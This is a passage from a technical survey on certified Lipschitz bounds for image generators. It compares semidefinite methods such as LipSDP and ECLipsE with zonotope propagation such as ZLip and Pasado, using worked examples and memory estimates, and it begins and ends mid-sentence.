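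Fazlyab and colleagues offer three variants. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per unit, as above, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer. LipSDP-Network, which they call the most accurate, adds multipliers for pairs of units. On the worked network, LipSDP-Layer gives a bound of 6.16, between the exact value of 6 and the product bound of 6.32.

However, the pairwise inequality behind LipSDP-Network is false for ReLUs. It assumes that when the difference between two units' inputs changes, the difference between their outputs changes by between 0 and 1 times as much. Suppose the inputs to two units go from (1, −2) to (2, −1). Both rise by 1, so the difference between them stays the same. But the first unit's output rises by 1 while the second's stays at 0, so the difference between the outputs changes. The proof assumes that both units follow the same curve, but they start from different points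 on it. LipSDP-Network's values are therefore not certified, and only the other two variants count here.

### Counting hidden units

With more hidden layers, M has one row of blocks for the latent vector and one for each hidden layer, and its only nonzero off-diagonal blocks link adjacent layers. The outputs enter only through W_KᵀW_K, which is part of the last hidden layer's diagonal block and has that layer's width, so M is the same size for 3,072 outputs as for 10. (*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* writes an equivalent condition with a separate block for the outputs, which would add 3,072 rows.) A final sigmoid or tanh needs no extra block if we multiply the bound by the activation's largest slope.

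A generator's many outputs, the main difficulty for methods that work pixel by pixel, therefore add almost nothing to LipSDP's computational load. The number of hidden units limits it instead. The table applies this count to Jordan and Dimakis's networks. The sizes are calculated from the published layer lists, not measured. For the DCGAN, they assume that each stride-2 layer doubles the side of the image, which takes 4-by-4 maps to 32 by 32 in three steps, as CIFAR-10 requires.

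| Generator | Hidden units | One dense matrix M | Two widest neighbouring layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest decoder | 200 + 400 = 600 | 3 MB | 600 |
| Medium decoder | 100 + 200 + 400 = 700 | 4.5 MB | 600 |
| Fully connected GAN | 256 + 512 + 1,024 = 1,792 | 29 MB | 1,536 |
| CIFAR-10 DCGAN | 4,096 + 8,192 + 16,384 = 28,672 | 6.6 GB | 24,576 |

Published running times suggest that semidefinite programming could handle the first three. On a 9-core computer with 16 GB of memory, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units, 28 seconds for 1,000, 201 seconds for 2,000 and 735 seconds for 3,000. With a 60-second limit, Nazarov and colleagues could solve random networks of up to nine layers of 64 units, or 576 units in total. Jordan and Dimakis name Fast-Lip as the only other nontrivial method that accepts vector-valued networks and scales to their generators. That seems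 right for the DCGAN, but semidefinite programming also seems feasible for the fully connected decoders if an ℓ2 bound over all inputs is acceptable.

For the DCGAN, one matrix in double precision takes 6.6 GB, and a standard interior-point solver keeps several matrices of that size. The published time rose ninefold between 1,500 and 3,000 units, slightly faster than the cube of the number of units. Cubic growth from 3,000 to 28,672 units would increase the time from 12 minutes to more than a week, and the machine would need far more memory.

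None of the LipSDP runs in these three papers used a decoder or a generator. Fazlyab and colleagues tested random networks and MNIST and Iris classifiers, and Nazarov and colleagues used random networks and digit classifiers. Jordan and Dimakis ran LipSDP only on toy networks with two inputs.

### Why savings on depth help a DCGAN little

Fazlyab and colleagues' largest run was on a network with 50,000 hidden units, more than the DCGAN has. They split its 500 layers of 100 units into sub-networks of five layers, bounded each with its own semidefinite programme, and multiplied the bounds. LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 4. Multiplying the bounds brings back the misalignment error of the product bound, but only where the network was split.

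Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid that loss. The blocks of M connect only neighbouring layers, so most of M is zero. This lets them use a theorem on chordal sparsity to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The bound stays the same, and the computational advantage over LipSDP grows with depth.

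Yuezhu Xu and S. Sivaranjani's ECLipsE (2024) also splits the matrix inequality, but solves the pieces one after another. Each piece involves the weights of two consecutive layers, and a matrix carries the result from one piece to the next, so the total time grows linearly with depth. The splitting is exact, but the algorithm chooses each layer's multipliers before it reaches the later layers, so its bound can be looser than the joint optimum. Xu and Sivaranjani's *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite programming.

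They also write that the computation LipSDP needs grows exponentially with depth. That overstates the difficulty, because each added layer enlarges the matrix only by that layer's width, and solvers handle semidefinite programmes in polynomial time.

These savings depend on the shape of the network. A network with 500 layers of equal size breaks into many small pieces, but a DCGAN has only three hidden layers, each twice as large as the one before. If each piece covers two neighbouring layers, the largest piece has 8,192 + 16,384 = 24,576 rows. A dense matrix of that size takes 4.8 GB, only about a quarter less than the original 6.6 GB.

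The same problem arises in feedback control. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a system containing a neural network converges and responds only moderately to disturbances. The full programme grows with the total number of neurons, but the paper's reduced conditions depend only on the widths of the last two layers. This makes the programme much smaller for a controller whose last layers are narrow, but a DCGAN would benefit less because its last two hidden layers are the widest.

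A closed-form variant of ECLipsE is more promising for this shape. It uses one multiplier per layer, computed from a largest singular value without solving a semidefinite programme. For the DCGAN, its largest matrix would have 16,384 rows and take about 2.1 GB, which a workstation can store and invert. On the worked network it gives a bound of 6.16, the same as LipSDP-Layer to two decimals. The gain over the product bound is therefore small here, but it could be larger in deeper networks, where misalignment between more layers loosens the product bound.

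### Using the structure of convolutions

LipSDP accepts convolutional networks only after they are unrolled into fully connected ones. Storing a convolution as a dense matrix wastes memory, because a convolution repeats the same few weights at every position. Fazlyab and colleagues left the use of convolutional structure to future work.

One way to avoid unrolling is to never form M. Xu and Sivaranjani describe Zi Wang and colleagues' 2024 method as turning the matrix constraint into an eigenvalue optimisation problem and using automatic differentiation to save memory. Multiplying M by a vector requires only the layers, their transposes and the multipliers. For the DCGAN, such a vector has 28,772 entries and takes about 0.2 MB.

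An approximate solution can still yield a certificate. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of M is at most a small ε > 0, and the layer norms give ‖t‖² ≤ c‖v‖². Then the derivation above proves that ‖W_2 t‖² ≤ (ρ + ε(1 + c))‖v‖². But ε must be a proven upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, and iterative methods usually approach that eigenvalue from below, as power iteration does for singular values. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* cites first-order methods of this kind but still describes LipSDP's descendants as much less scalable than the product of layer norms.

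Patricia Pauli and colleagues took another route in 2023 and 2024, which Xu and Sivaranjani classify as dissipativity-based. They treat a convolution as a dynamical system that moves across the image and remembers the inputs it still needs. A small example shows the principle. The kernel (1, 1) turns a row of pixels u_1, u_2, … into sums y_i = u_i + u_(i−1), so the system has to remember only the previous pixel, x_i = u_(i−1). Assign it the stored energy 2x_i². At each position,

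2x_(i+1)² − 2x_i² ≤ 4u_i² − y_i²,

because the right side minus the left is (u_i − x_i)². If we add these inequalities over the whole row, the stored energies cancel except at the two ends. The memory starts at zero and its final energy can't be negative, so the sum of the y_i² is at most 4 times the sum of the u_i². The layer's norm is therefore at most 2 for a row of any length.

In general, the energy is a quadratic function of the memory, and a semidefinite programme chooses the coefficients of that function. For images, one part of the memory moves along rows and another along columns. The same programme can include slope inequalities for the activations, with one multiplier for each feature map. The last hidden layer of the DCGAN would then need 64 multipliers instead of 16,384, and the matrix size would depend on the number of maps and the kernel size, not on the image size.

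The same scheme could handle transposed convolutions. Applying Grishina and colleagues' regrouping of strided convolutions to a transposed layer gives a stride-1 convolution followed by a rearrangement of the values that preserves their norm. This scheme fits a DCGAN best of the semidefinite approaches because it exploits the repeated weights that make the unrolled matrix so large.

### Bounds for a small latent region

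All the LipSDP bounds so far hold over the whole latent space. They allow every ReLU any slope from 0 to 1, even if a unit stays off throughout the region of interest. ECLipsE-Gen-Local instead gives each unit its own slope range. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrowing any of these ranges never loosens the bound from the full matrix inequality.

The method obtains the ranges one layer at a time. The part of the network already processed gives an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant for the value entering each unit of the next layer. If that constant is L, the region is an ℓ2 ball of radius r, and the value at its centre is a, then the unit's input stays between a − Lr and a + Lr. These ranges show which ReLUs are always on or always off, and the method uses the resulting slopes in the next matrix inequality and moves on. (For tanh, the paper prints a formula that evaluates the largest slope at the endpoint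 nearer zero. If the range contains zero, this misses the true maximum of 1, and a certificate has to use the general definition instead.)

To cover a latent box with half-side ε, the ball needs a radius of √k·ε, which is 0.5 for k = 100 and ε = 0.05. In the first layer, the ball gives ranges at least as wide as those from interval arithmetic. They are about 25% wider for Gaussian weights, and equal if a unit's weights all have the same absolute value. In the worked network, each unit's weights have the same absolute value, so the ball of radius √2/2 around (1, 0.5) gives the same ranges as in the first section. The ℓ2 bounds are then as follows.

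| Method on the worked network | All inputs | With slopes from the box |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| Closed form, one multiplier per layer | 6.16 | 2.45 |
| One multiplier per unit | 6 | 2 |
| Exact value | 6 | 2 |

With one multiplier per unit, the bound approaches 2 as the multipliers of the two stable units grow. The closed form stays at 2.45 because it uses the same multiplier for the third unit, which is always off, as for the other two. Deleting the third unit lowers the closed form to 2 as well.

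This use of local information probably matters more for generators than a tighter global programme, because a decoder can be nearly flat around an encoded image and very steep elsewhere. Xu and Sivaranjani report that on very small regions their bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the region's centre, a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. They mention encoder-decoder networks as a possible application because the method can also bound selected layers and outputs.

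### Comparing ℓ2 bounds with bounds on L^(∞,1)

LipSDP and the descendants described here bound L^(2,2), while most bounds on generators concern L^(∞,1). The two constants satisfy

L^(2,2) ≤ L^(∞,1) ≤ √(kn)·L^(2,2).

The first inequality holds because the ℓ1 norm of the output change is at least its ℓ2 norm, and the ℓ∞ norm of the latent step is at most its ℓ2 norm. The second is the conversion introduced earlier, with a factor of about 554 for the CIFAR-10 DCGAN (k = 100, n = 3,072). Fazlyab and colleagues state the conversion with a single dimension for inputs and outputs. Using 3,072 for both would give a factor of 3,072, more than five times as large as necessary.

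The ratio varies widely even among linear generators with L^(2,2) = 1. If one latent coordinate controls one pixel and nothing else changes, L^(∞,1) is also 1. If each of the 100 coordinates controls its own pixel, L^(∞,1) is 100. If all coordinates brighten all pixels equally, it is 554. For a generator that preserves lengths and spreads each coordinate's effect randomly over the whole image, L^(∞,1) is at least about 442, so the converted bound is at most about 25% too high.

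A smaller number is therefore not necessarily a better bound. Suppose one method proves an ℓ2 bound of 20 for the DCGAN and another proves that L^(∞,1) is at most 5,000. The first result implies a bound of only about 11,100 on L^(∞,1), so the second method gives the stronger guarantee for that constant. But the second result implies an ℓ2 bound of only 5,000, which is 250 times the first method's bound.

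The factor √(kn) comes from treating every coordinate and every pixel alike, which isn't necessary. Fazlyab and colleagues mention that their framework also accepts quadratic norms, and these allow a different weight for each. If a programme proves that the output change y satisfies

y_1²/μ_1 + … + y_n²/μ_n ≤ d_1v_1² + … + d_kv_k²

for some positive weights, then L^(∞,1) is at most the square root of (μ_1 + … + μ_n)·(d_1 + … + d_k). Equal weights give back √(kn), but the programme can choose better ones, for example by giving a tiny μ to background pixels that hardly change. In the case where one coordinate controls one pixel, the bound drops from 554 to as close to 1 as we like.

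For a linear generator, the best weights give the standard semidefinite relaxation of the ∞→1 norm. Jordan and Dimakis note that the relaxation's value is less than 1.783 times the true one. For the two-pixel generator (z1 + z2, z1 − z2), equal weights are the best choice and give 2√2, about 2.83, while the true value is 2. For a nonlinear generator, the slope inequalities loosen the bound further. The output weights also need their own block in the matrix, which adds 3,072 rows for a CIFAR-10 generator.

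## How does propagating sets of vector-Jacobian products work?

ZLip, the method that Jordan and Dimakis developed for generators, bounds L^(∞,1) directly over a chosen latent box. It starts from the dual form of the Lipschitz constant, the largest ℓ1 norm of J(x)ᵀu over all latent vectors x in the box and all vectors u in the cube [−1, 1]^n. Backpropagation computes J(x)ᵀu for one x and one u, and ZLip applies the same steps to sets, so a single run covers every x and every u.

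Interval arithmetic can do this too, but it keeps only a range for each coordinate. On the example network it gave a bound of 8, where the true value is 4. ZLip uses zonotopes, which also record how the coordinates depend on one another. Jordan and Dimakis point out that replacing the zonotopes with boxes in both passes turns ZLip into Fast-Lip.

### The two passes

For a generator with K linear layers, transposing the chain rule gives

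J(x)ᵀu = W_1ᵀ · D_1(x) · W_2ᵀ · … · D_(K−1)(x) · W_Kᵀ · u,

where D_i(x) holds the slopes of the activations after layer i. The weights are known, but the slopes depend on x, so ZLip has to bound them first.

The forward pass starts from the latent box. At each layer, it computes a set containing every possible pre-activation value and uses that set to find each unit's range. The range gives an interval for the unit's slope, as in Fast-Lip. The pass then computes a set containing every possible post-activation value, which becomes the input to the next layer.

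The backward pass starts from the cube of vectors u and applies the factors of the formula from right to left. If the generator ends in a sigmoid or a tanh, the pass first multiplies each entry of u by the slope interval of its pixel. It then alternately multiplies the current set by a transposed weight matrix and by the slope intervals of the layer it has reached, ending with W_1ᵀ. The result is a set Y in the k-dimensional latent space.

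By the soundness theorem, if every set in both passes contains everything its step can produce from the set before it, then Y contains J(x)ᵀu for every x in the latent box and every u in the cube. To prove this, Jordan and Dimakis follow an arbitrary x and u through the network. The latent vector x lies in the first forward set, so its values at each layer lie in that layer's set, and its slopes lie in the slope intervals. The vector u lies in the first backward set, so each partial product lies in the corresponding backward set, and the final product J(x)ᵀu lies in Y. Any upper bound on the ℓ1 norm over Y is therefore a certified bound on L^(∞,1).

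The theorem holds for any family of sets, and a looser enclosure only makes Y larger. ZLip always loses some information between the passes because it stores the slopes as a box, so the backward pass can combine slopes that never occur at the same latent vector.

The formula Jordan and Dimakis print for tanh and sigmoid slopes has the same flaw as Xu and Sivaranjani's. It misses the maximum slope, which occurs at zero, when the interval contains zero. On the interval from −1 to 2, it gives a largest tanh slope of 0.42 instead of 1. Their general definition, which takes the minimum and maximum of the derivative over the set, is correct. The error matters even for ReLU generators, since most of them end in a sigmoid or tanh.

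### Arithmetic with zonotopes

A zonotope in d dimensions is the set

Z(c, E) = {c + Ey : every entry of y is between −1 and 1},

with a centre c and a matrix E of d rows. Each column of E is a line segment that the set can move along in either direction, independently of the other columns. A box is the special case in which E is diagonal. The latent box and the cube of vectors u are both boxes, so ZLip represents its two starting sets exactly.

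Three operations cover most of what ZLip needs:

- An affine map x ↦ Ax + b turns Z(c, E) into Z(Ac + b, AE). This is exact, however many affine maps follow one another.
- The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. For zonotopes, it adds the centres and places the columns side by side in one matrix.
- Coordinate i ranges over c_i ± (|E_i1| + |E_i2| + …), because each entry of y can take the sign that pushes the coordinate furthest. More generally, the largest value of aᵀx on the zonotope is aᵀc + ‖Eᵀa‖_1.

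Exact affine maps remove the error that interval arithmetic accumulates from one linear layer to the next.

In the worked network, the latent box has centre (1, 0.5) and columns (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The first layer maps it to a zonotope with centre (1.5, 0.5, −7) and columns (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, −0.5, 1). The zonotope has the same coordinate ranges as the interval box, but it also preserves the relation between the first two coordinates, which add up to 2z1 and so have a sum between 1 and 3. The interval box allows any sum from 0 to 4.

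### Fitting a band around an activation

An activation bends a zonotope into a shape that is no longer a zonotope, so some error is unavoidable here. ZLip handles each coordinate t separately. It replaces φ(t), the activation's value, with a straight line plus a bounded error:

φ(t) = λt + b + μe, for some e between −1 and 1.

The term λt scales the existing columns in that coordinate, b shifts the centre, and μe adds one new column whose only nonzero entry is μ. If the equation has a solution for every t in the coordinate's range [l, u], the new zonotope contains all the true values.

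The remaining step is to choose λ and b to minimize μ. In a plot of φ(t) against t, the points at most μ above or below the line form a band with slanted top and bottom edges and vertical sides. Jordan and Dimakis call this band a vertical parallelogram and look for the one with the least vertical height that contains the graph.

The construction starts from the graph's convex hull, the smallest convex shape around it. At each t, the hull has a top h⁺(t) and a bottom h⁻(t), and the gap between them is largest at some t*. Any band has to contain both points at t*, so its height 2μ is at least that gap. A band of exactly this height always exists. The gap is a concave function with its maximum at t*, so for some slope λ, the line through the top point stays above the whole hull and the parallel line through the bottom point stays below it. These two lines are the edges of the best band.

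**ReLU.** Suppose l < 0 < u. The bottom of the hull is the ReLU itself, and the top is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), whose slope is u/(u − l). The gap is largest at the kink, t = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). So

λ = u/(u − l) and μ = b = −lu/(2(u − l)).

The unstable unit in the worked network has l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so λ is 0.75 and μ is 0.1875. Its value after the ReLU lies between 0.75t and 0.75t + 0.375.

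**Tanh on a positive interval.** For 0 ≤ l < u, the tanh is concave. The top of the hull is then the curve, and the bottom is the straight line between its endpoints, with slope λ = (tanh u − tanh l)/(u − l). The gap is largest where the curve has this same slope. Since the derivative of tanh t is 1 − tanh² t, that happens at

t* = artanh √(1 − λ).

The band has slope λ and a height equal to the gap at t*. For example, on the interval from 0 to 2, λ is 0.482, t* is 0.907 and the gap is 0.283, so μ is 0.141.

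If the interval contains zero, the tanh is convex on one side of zero and concave on the other. The top of the hull runs straight from the left endpoint to a point where it touches the curve, then follows the curve. The bottom mirrors this from the right endpoint. Jordan and Dimakis find the touching points numerically, add the numerical error to the height of the band, and compare the gap at four candidate points.

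After the ReLU, the zonotope for the worked network gives the following ranges for the two outputs.

| Output | True range | Zonotope | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 to 3 | 0.875 to 3.25 | 0.5 to 4 |
| f2 | 0 to 2 | −0.25 to 2.125 | −1 to 2.5 |

In a deeper network than this example, these ranges would determine which later units count as unstable. If a unit in the next layer received f2 + 0.5, the zonotope range would show that the unit is always on. With intervals, it would count as unstable, and the backward pass would have to allow it any slope from 0 to 1.

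### Where the fit improves on DeepZ

DeepZ, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2018, already propagated zonotopes forward through classifiers to certify robustness, and it uses the same band for the ReLU as ZLip. So for a generator with ReLU hidden layers, only ZLip's backward pass is new.

For tanh and sigmoid, DeepZ's band is taller than necessary because its slope is the smaller of the function's two slopes at the ends of the interval. For tanh on the interval from 0 to 2, that slope is about 0.071, at 2, and the error term μ is 0.411, nearly three times ZLip's 0.141. Jordan and Dimakis show the effect on classifiers trained on a two-dimensional toy dataset, where their sets of reachable outputs are visibly smaller than DeepZ's.

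ZLip's band keeps more of the link between a unit's input and its output, but DeepZ's gives a tighter range for the output alone. DeepZ's band stays between tanh 0 and tanh 2, so the value after the activation keeps its exact range from 0 to 0.964. The top edge of ZLip's band reaches 1.247 at t = 2, a value tanh cannot return. Jordan and Dimakis describe minimising the error box as a reasonable heuristic, and it is not guaranteed to give the smallest set at the end of the network. The choice matters only for generators with tanh or sigmoid in their hidden layers, since a final activation contributes only its slopes to the Lipschitz bound.

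### Multiplying by an uncertain slope

In the backward pass, each coordinate t meets a slope s that lies somewhere in an interval [a, b]. Both are uncertain, and ZLip needs a band that contains every possible product s·t. Jordan and Dimakis again derive it from the convex hull, but splitting the slope into its midpoint and a remainder gives the same band more quickly. Let s = (a + b)/2 + r, where r is between −(b − a)/2 and (b − a)/2, and let M be the largest absolute value of t. Then

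s·t = ((a + b)/2)·t + r·t, and |r·t| ≤ (b − a)M/2.

In the band formula, λ = (a + b)/2 and μ = (b − a)M/2, where b is the slope limit. The formula's shift, also written b, is 0. No narrower band exists, because when |t| = M the product already covers an interval of length (b − a)M.

If the range of t contains zero, some other slopes λ may give a band of the same height, but not every slope between a and b does. The paper's appendix says that they all do, and an implementation that relied on this could be unsound. For example, let t range from −1 to 1 and s from 0 to 1. A band of height 1 and slope 1 that fits at t = 1 covers only −2 to −1 at t = −1, where the product can be 0. The main text gives the correct range of slopes and takes its midpoint, which is always (a + b)/2.

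The rule becomes simpler still in the backward pass, where every coordinate has a symmetric range [−m, m] and the centre of the zonotope is always zero. Stable ReLUs cause no error. An unstable ReLU halves the coordinate and adds an independent error of up to m/2:

s·t = t/2 + (m/2)·e, for some e between −1 and 1.

Shi and colleagues' linear bounds give the same band on a symmetric range. When u ranges over the whole cube, this method improves on theirs because it keeps the final set as a zonotope instead of bounding each coordinate of Jᵀu separately.

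A final sigmoid or tanh adds no columns if one merges parallel columns. Each pixel's entry of u ranges from −1 to 1 independently of the others, so multiplying it by a slope in [a, b], with a ≥ 0, gives exactly the range from −b to b. The cube becomes a box whose side for that pixel has length 2b.

### The worked network, backward

The vectors u = (u1, u2) fill the square with both entries between −1 and 1. The transposed second layer sends them to the three hidden units as

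(u1 + u2, u1 − u2, u1 + u2).

The first entry stays as it is and the third becomes zero. At the second, unstable unit, m is 2 and the entry becomes (u1 − u2)/2 + e. The transposed first layer adds the first two entries to get one latent coordinate and subtracts them to get the other. The final set is

Y = {(1.5u1 + 0.5u2 + e, 0.5u1 + 1.5u2 − e) : u1, u2 and e between −1 and 1}.

Its matrix has the columns (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5) and (1, −1), and its shape is a hexagon with corners at (3, 1), (1, 3), (−2, 2) and their negatives. Each coordinate can reach 3, but they cannot both do so at once, because their sum is always 2u1 + 2u2, which is at most 4.

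The exact products J(x)ᵀu fill the square from −2 to 2 in both coordinates, which has area 16. The hexagon has area 24, and the interval method's square, from −4 to 4, has area 64. The hexagon is too large only because of e. For example, at the corner (3, 1), u1, u2 and e are all 1. The entry that reaches the unstable unit is then u1 − u2 = 0, and multiplying 0 by any slope gives 0, not 1. ZLip allows the 1 because it sets the size of the error from the largest possible entry, 2, and applies that error whatever the actual entry is.

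### What the columns cost

The backward pass starts with one column per output value, and each unstable unit it passes adds another column. A larger latent box therefore makes ZLip slower and its bounds looser, whereas the running time of interval arithmetic depends only on the size of the network.

The column that starts at a given pixel becomes that pixel's row of the Jacobian, computed with slope 1/2 at every unstable ReLU. If no unit is unstable, the final matrix is exactly Jᵀ. Propagating the starting columns therefore takes as much work as computing one full Jacobian by backpropagation, one row at a time. Each unstable unit adds one more backpropagation, from that unit to the latent vector.

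Memory is the tighter limit. After the first backward step, the matrix has one row per unit of the last hidden layer and one column per output value. The following table gives its calculated size in single precision for DCGANs whose last hidden layer has 64 maps at half the image's resolution. These sizes leave out the columns for unstable units.

| Colour image | Units in the last hidden layer | Output values | Matrix |
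|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 16,384 | 3,072 | 0.2 GB |
| 64 × 64 | 65,536 | 12,288 | 3.2 GB |
| 256 × 256 | 1,048,576 | 196,608 | 825 GB |

Doubling the side of the image multiplies both dimensions of the matrix by 4, so the matrix has 16 times as many entries. An ordinary computer can store the full matrix for the CIFAR-10 DCGAN, but not the one for a 256-by-256 image.

Unstable units can increase these figures considerably. Each one adds a column, which starts with a single nonzero entry and takes almost no space until the next weight matrix spreads it over a whole layer. If all 16,384 units in the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 DCGAN were unstable, the matrix at the preceding layer, which has 8,192 units, would have 19,456 columns and take about 0.64 GB.

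### Fewer columns, or smaller ones

Jordan and Dimakis mention that the zonotopes could be pruned to a more manageable size, but leave this to future work. A standard way to prune a zonotope is to replace some of its columns with a box that contains their Minkowski sum. The half-width of the box in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the replaced columns' entries in that coordinate. The new zonotope contains the old one, so the bound remains certified, but the new zonotope loses the dependencies between coordinates that the replaced columns encoded.

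In the worked network, pruning the column (1, −1) would replace it with (1, 0) and (0, 1), which adds a column and enlarges the set. Pruning reduces the number of columns only if it replaces more columns than there are coordinates. At the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 DCGAN, the matrix has 16,384 rows and only 3,072 columns, so a box would need more columns than the original matrix. Pruning therefore saves least where the starting matrix is largest, but it could help nearer the latent vector, where the columns can greatly outnumber the rows.

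Two other approaches would keep the set exactly as ZLip defines it. One is to store only the nonzero entries. With a 4-by-4 kernel and stride 2, a pixel depends on at most four positions in each of the 64 maps, or 256 of the 16,384 units, so more than 98% of the CIFAR-10 matrix is zero. For a 256-by-256 image, the nonzero entries would take about 0.2 GB instead of 825 GB. The columns gain nonzero entries as they move back through the network, but with layers of this kind they reach at most nine positions per map, regardless of depth.

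The other approach is to process the columns in blocks. For ReLUs, the forward pass already fixes the factors 1, 1/2 and 0, so the columns affect one another only through m, the range of the entry at each unstable unit. This range is a sum of absolute values over all columns, so it can be accumulated block by block. This requires recomputing the columns for each layer instead of storing them, and only the final matrix, which has k rows, has to be kept. For a 256-by-256 image and 100 latent coordinates, the part of that matrix for the pixels takes about 79 MB.

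So memory need not prevent ZLip from handling larger images, but the computation still takes a long time. A 256-by-256 colour image requires 196,608 backpropagations, plus more for any unstable units.

### Pushing latent directions forward

By the original definition of the operator norm, L^(∞,1) is also the largest ℓ1 norm of J(x)v over latent directions v in the cube [−1, 1]^k. A method can therefore start with this cube and propagate it forward through W_1, then the first layer's activation slopes, and so on to the output image. The zonotope operations stay the same, but the starting matrix has only k columns, one for each latent coordinate, instead of one for each output value.

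For a DCGAN with 100 latent coordinates, the matrix at the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 generator would then take 6.6 MB instead of 0.2 GB, again without the columns for unstable units. For a 256-by-256 image, it would take 0.42 GB instead of 825 GB. The columns for unstable units would also tend to take less computation, because more than half of the CIFAR-10 DCGAN's hidden units are in the last hidden layer. A column that starts there passes through only one more weight matrix to reach the image, but through the whole rest of the network to go back to the latent vector.

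A drawback of the forward direction is that the final set lies in the n-dimensional image space, no longer in k dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 generator, the norm step has to work with all 3,072 rows of the set's matrix.

The two directions also lose precision in different places. In a generator with one hidden layer, suppose an unstable unit receives the change p from the latent side for a given v and the entry q from the image side for a given u. The uncertainty in the unit's slope then changes uᵀJv by at most |p|·|q|/2. The backward pass replaces |q| with its maximum over all u, while the forward version would replace |p| with its maximum over all v.

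This favours the forward version when there are few latent coordinates. The generator z ↦ (|z|, z), on the interval from −1 to 1, shows the difference in its simplest form. One can build it from two ReLUs as f1 = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) and f2 = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), and both units are unstable. A step of size 1 changes each output by at most 1, so L^(∞,1) is 2. The backward pass gives the set u2 + e1 − e2, which reaches 3. The forward version gives

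((e1 + e2)/2, v + (e1 − e2)/2),

whose largest ℓ1 norm is 2, the exact value. With a single latent coordinate, the largest norm occurs at v = 1 or v = −1, where p already has its largest absolute value at both units, so replacing |p| loses nothing. For a network with many inputs and a single output, the same reasoning favours the backward pass.

In the worked network, the two directions give the same set because the possible Jacobians are symmetric. In a deep generator, it is harder to predict which is tighter, since both lose precision at every layer. A typical decoder, with 20 latent coordinates and 784 pixels, is much more like the one-input example than a single-output network. This suggests, but does not prove, that the forward version will be at least competitive. One could also compute both bounds and keep the smaller.

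### Analyses with dual numbers

Jacob Laurel and several co-authors have developed this kind of forward propagation for general programs. It uses dual numbers a + bε, which hold a value a and its derivative b and follow the rules of calculus under addition, multiplication and division. *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (Laurel, Yang et al., 2022) describes DeepJ, which replaces both parts with intervals. One pass then bounds the derivatives of all outputs with respect to one input, so a function with k inputs needs k passes, which can run in parallel. Laurel and colleagues recommend the method for functions with few inputs, and an image generator fits that description well.

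On the worked network, the two passes give the same intervals for the Jacobian's entries as Fast-Lip, and so the same bound of 6. This agrees with a theorem in the paper that the dual intervals produce exactly the same bounds as an interval version of the chain rule applied in reverse. The forward direction therefore needs fewer passes here but does not tighten the intervals.

Every formula in this section assumes exact arithmetic, so a strict certificate must also account for floating-point rounding errors. DeepJ can do this, and doing so made it 2.8 to 4.1 times slower but hardly changed the bounds. Laurel and colleagues write that no other method offered this at the time.

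The DeepJ experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, not generators. The input was the strength of a haze, the strength of a contrast change or the angle of a rotation, and the Lipschitz constant measured how fast the classifier's outputs changed with it. Each perturbation maps one number to a whole image, so this step resembles a generator with k = 1. The classifier then reduces the image to ten outputs. On the largest network, which has more than 62,000 neurons, 100 images took a median of 15 seconds for haze or contrast. Splitting the input range into 25 pieces made the bounds much tighter, and this takes little computation with one parameter. Splitting each of 20 latent coordinates the same way would produce 25^20 boxes.

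Later the same year, *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the intervals with zonotopes. Its method uses shared columns for a unit's value and derivative, so it can record that a slope is high in the part of the region where the value is also high. ZLip loses that link when it stores the slopes as a box. Jordan and Dimakis note that their zonotope construction would also apply to the slopes, but they chose the box.

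The tests used fully connected MNIST classifiers with a single haze parameter as input and SoftPlus, a smooth version of the ReLU, as the activation. Depending on the haze range, the bounds were up to 6 times tighter than DeepJ's for a network with three layers, 31 times for four, 216 times for five and 11,850 times for a larger network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. The larger network took 0.58 seconds per image, compared with 0.12 for DeepJ. In the three smaller networks, the advantage was greatest at a medium haze range and shrank for very small or very large ones. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 instead of rising gradually, so shared columns would probably help less on most generators.

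*Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Qian and colleagues, 2023) introduced Pasado, which removes another source of error. The chain rule multiplies an activation's slope φ′(t) by an incoming derivative y. ZLip first encloses the slope and then the product, while Pasado treats φ′(t)·y as one function of t and y. Pasado fits a plane to sampled values of this function by linear regression. The fit alone doesn't guarantee a bound, so Pasado then finds the largest deviation between the plane and the function, which provably requires searching almost only the boundary of the region. This deviation has the same role as μ in ZLip's band.

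Pasado works forward or backward, with intervals or zonotopes. On its largest convolutional network, the Lipschitz bounds were up to 2,750 times tighter than those of the 2022 zonotope analysis. The other case studies cover financial models, monotonicity, and differential equations from climate science and chemistry. Because Pasado can work backward, ZLip could use Pasado's rule for decoders with tanh hidden layers.

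None of the three papers reports a test on an image generator, and their ratios come from comparisons with looser methods, mostly for a single input. For a generator with 20 or 100 latent coordinates, the directions also have to be propagated together. Running a separate pass for each coordinate gives k Jacobian columns, and adding up their ℓ1 norms ignores all cancellation between them. Propagating the whole cube of directions v forward as one zonotope avoids this loss because, apart from the errors at unstable units, the set contains only changes that a single latent step can produce.

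## How is the largest norm over the final set bounded?

The backward pass produces a zonotope Z(c, E) in the k-dimensional latent space that contains every vector-Jacobian product. The last step computes the largest ℓ1 norm of any point in this zonotope, or a proven upper bound on it. This value is the certified bound on L^(∞,1), so any overestimate in this step loosens the certified bound by the same amount.

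### The Grothendieck problem

Jordan and Dimakis prove that

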